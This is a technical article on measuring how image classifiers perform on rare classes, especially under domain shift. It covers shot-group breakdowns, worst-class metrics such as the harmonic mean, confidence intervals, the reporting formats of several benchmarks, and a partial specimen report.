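The easiest precaution, which requires no access to the pretraining data, is to test the pretrained model on both the original and the shifted test set before fine-tuning and report its accuracy for each shot group. If few-shot classes score 68% before fine-tuning and 54% after, fine-tuning caused the drop. If they were already weak, the cause is pretraining or the classes themselves.

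If the pretraining data are public, an evaluator can also group classes by both training count and pretraining count, for example by separating few-shot classes that were common in pretraining from those that were rare. The report should list the names used in the search, since "cash machine" and "ATM" give very different counts. For a closed model, the report should state which public dataset was used to estimate the pretraining counts.

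The groups soon become small. A fifth of the 136 few-shot classes in ImageNet-LT is 27 classes, which have about 270 images in ImageNet-V2. At an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone is about 6 points either way. An alternative is to keep every class separate and fit the log-odds of a correct answer to the logarithms of both counts.

On ImageNet-LT, such a fit can separate the effect of fine-tuning frequency from that of pretraining frequency, because the two counts are nearly independent. It may not separate them on wildlife camera data, because animals that cameras rarely photograph are usually rare on the web too. In that case, the evaluator could randomly remove some common animals' images from the fine-tuning set and fine-tune again. Any extra loss of recall on those animals would come from the smaller fine-tuning set, because their pretraining frequency hasn't changed.

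## What can the three groups themselves hide?

The three group scores can hide classes that the model almost never recognises, and a gap between the groups doesn't prove that scarce data caused it. The scores also depend on where the group boundaries are set and, in a new domain, are often based on very few test images. Detecting hidden failures within a group requires a measure that is more sensitive to the worst classes. The other problems require a better breakdown, with a check on how hard the classes are, suitable boundaries and a margin of error.

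### Failures inside a group

Suppose a model has a recall of 50% on each of five rare species at the first reserve. At the second, its recalls are 78%, 78%, 78%, 14% and 2%. The few-shot score, their average, is 50% at both reserves, although at the second the model misses nearly all images of one species and most images of another.

*No One Left Behind* (Du and Wu, 2023) compares five successive published methods on CIFAR-100-LT. Mean accuracy rose from 42.24% to 51.24%, but the lowest per-class recall stayed between 2% and 5%. Each class has 100 test images, so even the most accurate model recognised only five images of its worst class. Some few-shot classes also had higher recall than some medium- and many-shot classes, so the few-shot score may not include the worst class.

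Du and Wu therefore report three other measures. For n classes with recalls r₁ to rₙ, these are

- geometric mean: (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)
- harmonic mean: n ÷ (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)
- lowest recall: the smallest of the n values

In their example, two classes have recalls of 0.01 and 0.99. The ordinary mean is 0.50, the geometric mean 0.10 and the harmonic mean 0.02. For the five animals, the geometric mean falls from 50% at the first reserve to 27% at the second, and the harmonic mean falls from 50% to 8%. The harmonic mean drops so far because a class with 2% recall adds 50 to the sum of reciprocals, while a class with 78% recall adds only 1.3.

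If a single class has a recall of 0, the geometric and harmonic means are both 0, however high the recall of the other classes. Du and Wu avoid this by replacing zeros with 0.001, but the result then depends on the replacement value. If 998 classes have a recall of 50% and two have a recall of 0, the harmonic mean is 25% with a replacement of 0.001 and 4.5% with 0.0001. A report that uses the harmonic mean should also give the number of classes with zero recall.

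### Training for the worst classes

Du and Wu also train for these measures. The harmonic mean is numerically unstable to optimise, so they use the geometric mean as a substitute. Recall itself gives training nothing to follow, because each image counts only as right or wrong. They replace it with p, the average probability that the model gives the correct class on a class's images in the current batch:

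loss = −(1/C) Σ ln p

The sum covers the C classes. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, so a given increase in p lowers the loss most for the weakest classes. Du and Wu call this the geometric mean loss (GML). They keep a trained network's features fixed and retrain only its classifier, with a correction for class frequency like that of balanced softmax. They can also average the predictions of the old and new classifiers.

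The table shows the effect on ordinary cross-entropy training and on PaCo, a method that learns features by comparing images with one another.

| Dataset | Method | Mean | Geometric | Harmonic | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | Cross-entropy | 38.7 | 21.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Cross-entropy, GML | 41.1 | 36.6 | 31.3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | PaCo | 51.2 | 45.3 | 36.4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | PaCo, GML | 50.5 | 45.5 | 39.2 | 9 |
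| CIFAR-100-LT | PaCo, both classifiers | 49.8 | 45.7 | 41.0 | 15 |
| ImageNet-LT | PaCo | 58.5 | 51.3 | 21.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet-LT | PaCo, GML | 55.6 | 50.7 | 43.7 | 2 |
| ImageNet-LT | PaCo, both classifiers | 57.2 | 52.3 | 44.8 | 2 |

On CIFAR-100-LT, using both classifiers raises PaCo's lowest recall from 5% to 15% but lowers mean accuracy by 1.4 points. The trade-off is less clearly worthwhile on ImageNet-LT. Mean accuracy falls by 1.3 points, or about 650 of the 50,000 test images, while the lowest recall rises from 0 to 2%, which is one correct image out of 50. The harmonic mean doubles, but much of the increase comes from no class having zero recall any more.

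Plain cross-entropy improves in both respects, mostly because of the frequency correction. When Du and Wu retrained its classifier with reweighted cross-entropy instead of GML, the harmonic mean on CIFAR-100-LT already reached 27.6%, compared with 31.3% for GML.

The best argument for the ordinary mean is that it varies much less by chance than the lowest recall. ImageNetV2 has ten images per class, so a model with a true recall of 50% on all 1,000 classes would still have a 62% chance of scoring 0 out of 10 on at least one of them. Overlapping labels such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" will also keep at least one class's recall low in almost any model.

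A measure between the two extremes would be more useful, such as the share of classes with recall below 10% or the mean recall of the worst tenth of classes. *Investigating Class-level Difficulty Factors in Multi-label Classification Problems* (2020) supplements the mean with box plots of the class scores, which show the spread as well as the extremes. *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs* (2023) uses the variance of accuracy across classes. Variance should be reported with the mean, because a model that fails equally on every class has a variance of zero.

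### Rare or just difficult?

The three groups contain different classes, so the few-shot classes may score lower because they are harder to recognise. CIFAR-100-LT shows how easily this can happen. Du and Wu give the number of training images for class i, counting from 0 to 99, as an exponential that starts at 500. With a ratio of 100 between the largest and smallest class, that is

images in class i = 500 × 0.01^(i/99)

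CIFAR-100's classes are in alphabetical order. If a long-tailed version keeps that order, it might have 500 images of apples, 38 of otters, 11 of sunflowers and 5 of worms. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) found that two networks with different designs both often misclassified otters and girls, but rarely sunflowers, roads or motorcycles. Accuracy could therefore easily be higher on sunflowers, a few-shot class, than on otters, a medium-shot class.

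With only a few classes per group, such differences can reverse the expected order. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with LIFT on CIFAR-10-LT, accuracy was 96.6% on head classes, 95.7% on medium classes and 97.4% on tail classes.

A single long-tailed dataset can't separate a class's difficulty from its frequency. *Beyond Static Costs* (2026) measured how uncertain a network's predictions were for each class of CIFAR-10-LT during training, and found that classes with more uncertain predictions ended up with lower accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.94). It attributes this to intrinsic difficulty, because airplanes and cars were easy and dogs and horses were hard. But in the usual class order, airplanes and cars also have the most training images and horses are among the three smallest classes, so frequency could produce part of the correlation.

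The cleanest control for class difficulty is to reassign the classes to frequencies at random, retrain, and repeat, as Zhou and colleagues did with handwritten characters. Each class can then be compared with itself at different frequencies. Even two opposite orderings help. *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* includes versions of Digits-MLT in which the common digits of one become the rare digits of the other, although it uses them to study features and average accuracy rather than individual digits.

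A conservation group that can't obtain 4,000 photographs of its wild cat can instead test the effect of rarity by retraining with fewer photographs of deer. Suppose recall is 98% for deer and 10% for cats, and recall for deer falls to 30% when the group retrains with only a dozen deer photographs. By this comparison, the number of photographs accounts for 68 of the 88 points between the two animals. The other 20 points reflect the animals themselves, or how varied the cat photographs happen to be.

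A cheaper control uses a reference model trained on balanced data. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) defines relative accuracy as

relative accuracy = accuracy after long-tailed training ÷ reference accuracy

The reference is the better of two models trained on a balanced set of similar total size, one with cross-entropy and one with the method under test. Comparing against it separates progress on imbalance from improvements that would help any classifier. For example, after 90 epochs on ImageNet-LT, a method called MiSLAS reached 51.4% accuracy, slightly above balanced softmax at 50.8%. But MiSLAS also had a higher reference accuracy (58.3% compared with 57.3%), so its relative accuracy was lower (88.2% compared with 88.7%).

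The survey calculates relative accuracy only for all classes together, which can hide poor accuracy on rare classes, the problem that shot groups were meant to solve. After 200 epochs, ordinary training had higher relative accuracy than BBN, a two-branch network (81.0% versus 77.3%), but much lower few-shot accuracy (12.6% versus 43.7%). To test for difficulty, an evaluator has to divide each group's accuracy by the reference model's accuracy on the same classes.

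A ratio above 100% would be unsurprising for the many-shot classes of ImageNet-LT, because they average 228 images each, while a balanced set of the same total size has about 116 per class. For naturally imbalanced collections such as iNaturalist 2018, the survey could not calculate the ratio because there is no larger pool from which to draw a balanced set.

Under domain shift, the reference model needs a score in both domains. Suppose it recognises 60% of a group's photographs and 40% of its sketches. If the long-tailed model scores 30% and 20%, it reaches half the reference model's accuracy in both domains, and the extra difficulty of sketches accounts for its whole relative loss between photographs and sketches. If it scores 30% and 12%, it reaches 50% of the reference model's accuracy on photographs but only 30% on sketches, which suggests that scarce training data does more harm on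 sketches.

On ImageNet-LT, class difficulty is unlikely to explain much of the gap between groups. The tail classes were chosen largely at random, and CLIP scored almost equally on all three groups before fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each shot group and, as a test, gave the system each image's group. Few-shot accuracy then matched many-shot accuracy. This test favors the rare classes, since the few-shot classifier chooses among only 136 classes and the many-shot one among 391, but it still suggests that competition with common classes causes much of the few-shot deficit. There is no comparable evidence for most wildlife data, where the rare species may also be the small, nocturnal or well-camouflaged ones.

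### Moving the boundaries

The usual boundaries of 20 and 100 images do not suit every dataset. CIFAR-10-LT has only ten classes, and if their sizes fall exponentially from 5,000 to 50 images, eight are many-shot, two are medium-shot and none are few-shot. Li and colleagues therefore use boundaries of 200 and 1,000, which put four classes in the largest group and three in each of the others. The three tail classes have about 50 to 139 images each, and the largest would count as many-shot on ImageNet-LT. With ordinary cross-entropy, tail accuracy was 54.0% on CIFAR-10-LT and 9.0% on CIFAR-100-LT, but the two tail groups differ in the amount of data as well as in the task.

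Moving a boundary between groups can change their scores even when the model stays the same. Suppose recall on CIFAR-100-LT is 79.2% for the largest class and falls by 0.8 points with each smaller class, down to 0 for the smallest. Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern with cross-entropy. The table shows the scores with the lower boundary at 20 images and at 50.

| Lower boundary | Classes per group | Many | Medium | Few | Overall |
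|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 images | 35 / 35 / 30 | 65.6 | 37.6 | 11.6 | 39.6 |
| 50 images | 35 / 15 / 50 | 65.6 | 45.6 | 19.6 | 39.6 |

Moving the 20 weakest medium-shot classes into the few-shot group raises both groups' scores by 8 points, because those classes score lower than the remaining medium-shot classes but higher than the existing few-shot ones. Two papers with different boundaries could therefore report very different few-shot scores for identical predictions.

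How a paper treats classes exactly on a group boundary matters much less on a large dataset. Papers differ on whether a class with exactly 100 images counts as many-shot, but this affects only six classes of ImageNet-LT. Even if their recall were 30 points below that of the other many-shot classes, including them would lower the many-shot score by less than half a point. But in a group of three domain-class pairs, one pair on the boundary could change the score substantially.

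When the data come from several domains, the boundaries between the groups can also separate the domains. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* reports that a class in DomainNet126-MLT has 553 photographs on average but only 81 paintings. Every class has more than 100 photographs, so all class-photograph pairs are many-shot. An accuracy gap between many- and few-shot pairs is therefore partly a gap between photographs and other styles. Comparing the groups within one style at a time would avoid this.

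Papers usually give a dataset's imbalance ratio, which doesn't capture such differences. *Use Your Head* (2023), which studies long-tailed video recognition, recommends also reporting the length of the head and the percentage of few-shot classes. ImageNet-LT has a higher imbalance ratio than CIFAR-100-LT (256 versus 100) but a smaller percentage of few-shot classes (about 14% versus about 30%).

Grouping classes by frequency is still useful for comparing methods across papers that use the same dataset and boundaries. Evaluators can also show whether a conclusion holds under different boundaries, or avoid boundaries altogether by plotting each class's recall against the logarithm of its training count.

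### Too few test images

Benchmarks can balance their test sets by collecting or keeping the same number of images per class, but a rare animal is usually rare at the new reserve too. Suppose the model recognises 14 of 20 cats there, a recall of 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If the model recognises 14 of 20 cats at the second reserve, its recall is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 48% to 85%. If it recognised 40 of 50 at the first reserve, or 80%, then recall fell by 10 points, plus or minus about 23. The cats may be harder to recognise at the second reserve, but there are too few pictures to tell.

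The formula also assumes that the 20 pictures are independent. If a camera took all of them in one burst, they may provide little more information than a single picture. Du and Wu left out iNaturalist 2018 because it has only three test images per class, so a class can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

Averaging over many classes reduces the noise, which is the best argument for keeping the groups, but some groups have very few test images. The zero-shot pairs of OfficeHome-MLT probably have only 20 between them, and ERM scored 63.3 ± 7.2% on them over three training runs. If there are 20 images, the only results that match both the mean and the margin are 10, 12 and 16 correct answers, or 50%, 60% and 80%. The runs would then differ by up to 30 points, and the ±7.2 would be the standard error of the mean, although the paper describes its margins as standard deviations.

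That margin covers only the randomness of training, because all three runs used the same test images. A different set of 20 images could also have changed the scores. The same paper's highest zero-shot score on this benchmark is 66.7%, so the data can't establish that any method beats ERM on these pairs.

A common way to estimate the margin for a group is the bootstrap, which draws new test sets at random from the existing one, with repetition, and recalculates the score each time. Drawing only images answers a narrow question: how much could the score change with other pictures of these same classes? Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about rare classes in general also has to allow for the choice of classes. For K classes with n test images each, the squared standard error is approximately

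(variance of true recall between classes) ÷ K + (average of r(1 − r)) ÷ (K × n)

Suppose a few-shot group has 136 classes, with a mean recall of 45% and a standard deviation of 25 points between classes. With ten test images per class, the choice of classes contributes a standard error of 2.1 points and the choice of images contributes 1.2, which combine to 2.4. Fifty images per class would reduce the combined error only to 2.2, because more images of the same classes don't reduce the error from the choice of classes. With only three classes, that choice alone would contribute 14 points.

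A bootstrap interval for a group's accuracy should resample whole classes, each with all its test images. Also resampling images within each class would count the image noise twice and make the interval too wide, especially when classes have few images. To compare two models, or one model in two domains, the evaluator should use the same classes for both in each draw and recalculate the difference. Much of the effect of a class that is hard for both models then cancels out.

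## How do published evaluations report rare-class performance under shift?

Most published formats break results down by class or by domain, but not both. Of the formats compared here, only a table with shot-group results for every test domain, or a plot of individual classes in each domain, shows whether rare classes lose more accuracy than common ones. Chest X-ray and driving benchmarks also group classes by frequency, but they don't compare group scores for the same trained classes across hospitals or cities.

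### Shot groups in every test domain

The most direct format groups classes by their number of training examples and reports results for the same groups on each test set. Li and colleagues do this for ImageNet-LT, giving each group's mean recall on ordinary photographs, new photographs, sketches and corrupted images. Readers can see which groups lose accuracy in which domain, but the means can hide failures on individual classes.

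Reporting many-, medium- and few-shot accuracy under domain shift requires enough test images of every class in every domain. ImageNet has them because other researchers had already collected about 50 sketches per class. Wildlife images are harder to get, since researchers can't collect 50 photographs of a wild cat in a new reserve on demand.

Li and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that P(X|Y) is the same in training and testing. Sketches break that assumption, so only the experiments can support their method under domain shift.

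### Separate scores for domains and shot groups

The MDLT benchmarks report accuracy by domain and accuracy by shot group. These scores are the row and column averages of a domain-by-group table, so readers can't work out from them the accuracy for a particular shot group in a particular domain. In the invented example below, each cell has equal weight.

| Model | Photos, many | Photos, few | Sketches, many | Sketches, few |
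|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 80 | 20 |

Models A and B both score 70% on photographs, 50% on sketches, 80% on many-shot classes and 40% on few-shot classes. Model A's accuracy drops 20 points on each class group between photographs and sketches. Model B's accuracy stays the same on many-shot classes and drops 40 points on few-shot ones. The two models have identical scores by domain and by class group, so those scores don't show that Model B's entire loss is on few-shot classes.

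Some papers condense the domain scores further. The main MDLT table in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* gives only the average and worst-domain scores. These can rank methods differently, as on TerraInc-MLT, where RC-ALIGN has a higher average than BoDA but a lower worst-domain score (73.5% against 74.6%). The table doesn't show whether rare species caused the worst-domain difference.

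*Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Learning by Augmenting Disentangled Representations* instead gives every domain-class pair equal weight and reports one score for domains seen in training and another for new ones. On its long-tailed version of OfficeHome, its method TALLY beats ERM by 5.9 points in seen domains (67.0% against 61.1%) and 3.7 points in new ones (55.7% against 52.0%). Because each score is an average over pairs, the 3.7-point gain could come from any of them.

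### Unseen-domain accuracy and the harmonic score

Gu and colleagues report three numbers for each style they leave out of training. Two of them concern classes that occur in at least one training style:

- Acc-U is accuracy on these classes in the unseen style.
- Acc is accuracy on these classes averaged over all styles, including those seen in training.
- H is a harmonic score that also covers open classes, which occur in no training style. The model should reject an image of an open class, which it does when its confidence falls below a threshold.

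This kind of score is usually the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and accuracy on open classes, but Du and Wu take the harmonic mean of the accuracies on individual classes.

The three metrics can rank models differently. On AWA2-LTS, adding a meta-learning step to cross-entropy training raised Acc-U from 26.6% to 28.9% but lowered H from 37.8% to 33.8%. Which model is better depends on whether it will be used on animals absent from training. Because Acc includes classes missing from individual training styles, it can also reveal when a model has learned that certain animals don't occur in certain styles. None of the three metrics separates rare classes from common ones.

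### Macro-F1 at new camera locations

*WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for naturally occurring distribution shifts, includes a version of iWildCam that divides the images by camera. Models train on 129,809 images from 243 cameras, and the main test uses 42,791 images from 48 other cameras. Another test set of 8,154 images comes from the training cameras.

The main score is macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores of the classes that appear in the test set. For one class,

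F1 = 2 TP ÷ (2 TP + FP + FN)

A class's F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of the class's images that the model finds, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of other images that it wrongly gives this label. Unlike recall, F1 penalises a model that answers "cat" too readily. *WILDS* also reports average accuracy but relies on macro-F1, which better captures performance on rare species.

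Macro-F1 doesn't take training counts into account, so a low score doesn't show whether rare species are the cause. It is also very sensitive to species with few test images. If a species has two test images and the model goes from missing both to identifying one, with no false alarms, the species' F1 rises from 0 to 67%. With the 102 classes that Zhang and colleagues counted in the test set, that one image raises macro-F1 by 0.65 points and average accuracy by 0.002 points.

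*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which compares models in seen and new domains, notes that many species in iWildCam have ten or fewer test images, too few for a good estimate of how models perform on them.

### Average precision by frequency group

Object detection needs a different measure, because a model has to find objects as well as name them. *LVIS* (2019) presents a dataset for instance segmentation, in which a model outlines every object in an image. Its measure, average precision (AP), works as follows:

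1. Rank all the outlines that the model labels with a class, from most to least confident.
2. Count an outline as correct if it overlaps a real object of that class by enough. The overlap is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together.
3. Move down the ranking, calculating precision and recall at each point, and take the area under the resulting curve.
4. Average over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and then over the classes in each group.

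LVIS groups classes by the number of training images that contain them. According to *MosaicFusion* (2023), version 1.0 has 337 rare classes (1 to 10 images), 461 common ones (11 to 100) and 405 frequent ones (over 100). The common group therefore covers most of what other papers call medium-shot, plus the upper part of few-shot.

The first LVIS baseline had an average precision (AP) of 0.8% on rare classes. Some of its weakness on rare and common classes came from a default setting that discarded detections with a confidence below 0.05, because the model's confidence in those classes was typically low. Removing the cut-off substantially improved AP on common classes. A new domain could lower confidence further, and the same cut-off would then remove more correct detections.

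The rare-class score also measures different things in different papers. In the open-vocabulary test that *MosaicFusion* describes, training excludes all rare-class labels, so the score measures recognition without labelled examples. With or without those labels, the LVIS groups compare classes within one dataset and do not measure the effect of a change of domain.

### Recall against log frequency

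Plotting each class's recall against the logarithm of its training count avoids dividing classes into groups. For domain shift, an evaluator would plot one set of points per domain and fit a line to each, much as Udandarao and colleagues did with pretraining counts.

Suppose recall on photographs rises by 15 points with every tenfold increase in a class's training images, and recall on sketches rises by 25 points. The expected gap between a class with 1,000 images and one with 10 is then 30 points on photographs and 50 on sketches, so rare classes are further behind on sketches.

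Recall can't go below 0 or above 100%, so it is better to fit the line to log-odds. A class with no correct answers would have infinitely low log-odds, but adding half a correct and half a wrong answer to every class keeps the value finite. The plot shows failures that a group average would hide, but it is noisy. With ten test images, a class's measured recall can easily be 15 points away from its true recall.

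### Several class mixes

Another approach is to train on one long-tailed set and test on several mixes of class frequencies. Hong and colleagues (2021) do this in *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, as do Yifan Zhang and colleagues (2022) in work on test-agnostic long-tailed recognition. Some of the test mixes follow the training frequencies, one is uniform, and some are reversed, so that the rarest training class becomes the most common.

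In an invented example, ordinary training gives recalls of 95% for deer, 70% for foxes and 30% for cats. A rebalanced model gives 80%, 72% and 65%, respectively.

| Test mix (deer / foxes / cats) | Ordinary | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed, 70 / 25 / 5 | 85.5 | 77.3 |
| Uniform | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| Reversed, 5 / 25 / 70 | 43.3 | 67.5 |

The ordinary model is more accurate only if the test set's class mix resembles the training set's. For a fixed classifier, the per-class recalls are enough to calculate accuracy under any class mix, and this estimate is less noisy than one obtained by discarding test images to create that mix. If a test set has 50 images per class, reducing it to a 50:1 ratio leaves only one image of the rarest class.

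The format is more useful for models that adjust to the class mix of the test set. Such a model might estimate the test class frequencies and add their logarithms to its logit-adjusted scores. Its recall on each class then depends on the mix, so recalls measured on one mix can't be used to predict those on the others.

All the mixes draw on the same pool of images, so P(X|Y) doesn't change. They test label shift but not changes in the images themselves, such as a move to sketches or infrared. A combined test has to vary both the class mix and the images. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) does this on iWildCam, first with new cameras alone and then with new cameras and a randomly drawn class mix. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that should contain the true one at a stated rate, and the paper measures the gap between the stated and actual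 rates. The experiment separates the two shifts, but the actual rate is averaged over common and rare species.

### Chest X-rays

In the CXR-LT challenges, models detect findings in chest X-rays, where one image can show several. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025) divides the findings into head (in over 10% of training images), medium (1% to 10%) and tail (under 1%). It reports mean average precision (mAP) for each group and the unweighted mean of the three, which gives the 9 head findings as much total weight as the 16 tail findings.

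*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses five groups: normal images, and findings that are common (over 10%), medium (1% to 10%), rare (0.1% to 1%) or very rare (under 0.1%). Performance falls steadily from the common findings to the very rare ones. The training set has 142,928 images, so if the percentages refer to it, a "very rare" finding can have over 100 training images, enough to count as many-shot on ImageNet-LT.

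The challenge trains models on 30 findings from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and tests them on those findings with 1,400 images from the same collection. A second test uses 79 images from the NIH Chest X-ray dataset and covers only six findings, for which models received no training labels, so it measures zero-shot recognition in a new setting. Because the 30 trained findings are tested only on PadChest images, the results can't show how accuracy in each frequency group differs between hospitals.

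Dong and colleagues also tested performance on the 30 findings using altered copies of the images, which they enlarged or shrank, shifted and sometimes covered with noise. The winning model's mAP fell from 58.5% to 52.9%. This is a mild, artificial domain shift, and the average doesn't show which findings account for the fall.

Even within PadChest, comparing scores requires care, because AP, like precision, depends on how common a finding is in the test set. Suppose a model detects 80% of the cases of each finding and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images. Its precision is 80% for a finding present in 20% of images but 7% for one present in 0.5%, although it recognises both equally well. So mAP would be lower for rare findings than for common ones even if scarce training data did no harm.

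Three entries on the leaderboard in *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) performed at about chance. Their AUROC was 0.50, meaning that they ranked a positive image above a negative one only half the time, and their mAP was about 5.8%. In the NIH set, every image shows at least one of the six findings, so random ranking would give an mAP of about 17% or more. An mAP of 40% would therefore be a much weaker result on the NIH set than on the 30 known findings.

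Dong and colleagues prefer mAP to AUROC because AUROC can look reassuring when most images are negative. This is a good reason to use mAP in a clinic, where false alarms matter. But AUROC is better suited to comparing frequency groups or hospitals because it doesn't depend on how common a finding is, so a report should give both.

Very rare findings also complicate the confidence intervals. Dong and colleagues draw new test sets by resampling whole images, and leave a finding out of the average whenever a draw contains no case of it. A finding with two cases among 1,400 images would be left out in about 14% of draws, so the interval mixes averages over different sets of findings.

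### Driving

*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) and its successor, *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023), group classes into many, medium and few by the number of labelled objects within each of two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. CenterPoint, a detector that uses laser scans, reaches 3.5% mAP on the rare classes of nuScenes and 30.2% on those of Argoverse 2.

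The two datasets have different classes, so the difference of 26.7 points doesn't measure the effect of moving between cities. The 2023 paper suggests that CenterPoint does better on Argoverse 2 because that dataset's rare classes have more examples. A test under shift would train a detector in one city and score it on the same groups of classes in another.

Argoverse 2 has only 26 classes, so a paper can also report results for every class. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) lists CenterPoint's AP as 67.6% for vehicles and 0.5% for wheelchairs, with a mean of 22.0%. Readers can group the classes themselves, but they can't safely compare these results with those in the earlier papers, because *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* evaluates Argoverse 2 at 50 metres, while *Voxel Densification* uses a range of up to 200 metres.

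A low AP for wheelchairs could mean that the detector misses them or that it finds them and calls them something else. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detection across domains, recommend four extra measurements in the new domain:

- the share of real objects for which the detector proposes a box
- classification accuracy when the detector receives the correct boxes
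- the average error in the position of correctly detected objects
- the gap between the detector's confidence and how often it is right

Deshmukh and colleagues don't define these measures by class frequency, but an evaluator could calculate each one for every frequency group. If a detector stops producing boxes for wheelchairs in a new city, retraining the classifier can't bring them back. Deshmukh and colleagues also point out that one city may have more pedestrians than another, which would change precision too.

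### The formats side by side

| Format | Example | What it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot groups for each test domain | Li and colleagues | Which groups lose accuracy in which domain? | Failures inside a group |
| Domain scores beside shot scores | MDLT benchmarks | Which domains and which groups are weak? | Rare classes within one domain |
| Balanced accuracy in seen and new domains | *Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Learning by Augmenting Disentangled Representations* | How well do models do in new domains if all pairs count equally? | Which pairs lose |
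| Acc-U, Acc and H | Gu and colleagues | Does the model cope with new styles and unknown classes? | Rare against common classes |
| Macro-F1 at new locations | *WILDS* | Are labels complete and reliable across species? | Training counts; changes in class mix |
| AP by frequency group | *LVIS*, *CXR-LT 2024* | Can the model find rare objects or findings without many false alarms? | Domain shift, unless repeated elsewhere |
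| Recall against log frequency, by domain | Adapted from Udandarao and colleagues | Does the effect of scarce data grow in a new domain? | Little, but single points are noisy |
| Several class mixes | Hong and colleagues | Does the model cope with label shift? | Changes in appearance |

### Checking the arithmetic

A breakdown also lets readers check the overall score. Li and colleagues' table of ImageNet-LT results includes DiVE, a method that trains one network on the predictions of another. The row gives 64.1% for many-shot classes, 50.4% for medium-shot, 30.7% for few-shot and 49.4% overall. With the class counts of 385, 479 and 136 that fit their table, the group scores imply

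0.385 × 64.1 + 0.479 × 50.4 + 0.136 × 30.7 = 53.0

Rounding can't explain a difference of 3.6 points. The original paper, *Distilling Virtual Examples for Long-tailed Recognition* (He, Wu and Wei, 2021), reports 64.06% on many-shot classes, 50.41% on medium-shot, 31.46% on few-shot and 53.10% overall, which are consistent with one another. Its table also has a row for τ-normalisation, with 30.70% on few-shot classes and 49.40% overall. Someone probably copied those two numbers into the DiVE row.

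The error changes DiVE's rank in the table. At 49.4%, DiVE appears slightly worse than classifier retraining (49.6%), but at 53.1% it is ahead of the logit-adjusted loss (52.0%).

The check exposed the wrong overall score but would have missed the wrong few-shot score. The few-shot classes have so little weight that replacing 31.46 with 30.7 changes the overall score by only 0.1 points, and even a five-point error would change it by only 0.7. The check also needs a balanced test set and correct group sizes. *CXR-LT 2024* reports splitting 40 findings into groups of 9, 14 and 16, which add up to 39, so a reader can't tell which group the missing finding belongs to.

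### Choosing the model

Researchers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best validation score. If that score is an average, they may discard the versions that were good at rare classes before they break down the results by class frequency in the final table.

Consider a validation set with the training frequencies of ImageNet-LT, where many-shot classes supply 77% of the images and few-shot classes 1.4%. A version that gains half a point on many-shot classes and loses 20 points on few-shot classes changes the average by

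0.77 × 0.5 − 0.014 × 20 = +0.1

The researcher would select this version. A balanced validation set helps, because the same version would lose 2.5 points on it, but it doesn't solve the problem of domain shift. When Li and colleagues added Focal-SAM to LIFT, the gain on few-shot sketches barely showed in the average on ordinary photographs, where Focal-SAM led the next-best SAM variant by only 0.1 points, or 20 images in a validation set of 20,000.

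Choosing a method by its results in the training domains can also favour the wrong one. On the long-tailed version of VLCS in *Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Learning by Augmenting Disentangled Representations*, a method called LISA scores higher than ERM in seen domains (74.7% against 73.3%) but lower in new ones (66.4% against 67.6%). These differences are small and may be partly due to chance. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* selects its settings on validation data from the training domains. This rightly keeps the test domain out of the choice, but it favours settings that suit familiar domains.

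*WILDS* allows better model selection by supplying 14,961 validation images from 32 cameras that appear in neither training nor testing, in addition to 7,314 from the training cameras. Researchers can select a model on these new locations without using images from the test cameras, and can use a score that gives more weight to rare species.

The choice of measure, like the choice of images, can change which model ranks highest. CXR-LT 2026 ranks teams by mAP. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the winner had an F1 score of 0.35, while the third-placed team had the highest F1, 0.45. A hospital that needed yes-or-no answers at that threshold might have preferred the third-placed model.

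Selecting directly on few-shot recall is risky because the score is noisy. If 20 equally good versions each have a standard error of 2.4 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 4.5 points better than it is. Taking ten validation images from a class with 15 also leaves only five for training. A reasonable compromise is to select on the unweighted mean of the many-, medium- and few-shot scores, state this rule before training, and report the final scores on separate test images.

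### A specimen report

The numbers below are invented. They describe a classifier for 40 animal species, trained at reserve A and tested at reserves A and B.

The training set has 4 to 4,000 images per species. Many-shot species have over 100 images, medium-shot species 20 to 100 and few-shot species under 20. All 40 species occur in both test sets, which contain at most one image from each burst.

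| Group | Species | Training images | Test images, A | Test images, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 12 | 21,600 | 600 | 600 |
| Medium | 16 | 800 | 800 | 640 |
| Few | 12 | 120 | 240 | 120 |

The researchers chose the model based on the mean of the three groups' recalls at a third reserve, and didn't use reserve B until the final test. The next table gives mean per-class recall in percent, with 95% intervals from resampling whole species within each group. The change is the difference in recall between the two reserves for the same species.

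| Group | Reserve A | Reserve B | Change in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 88 (84 to 92) | 79 (73 to 85) | −9 (−13 to −5) | 90% |
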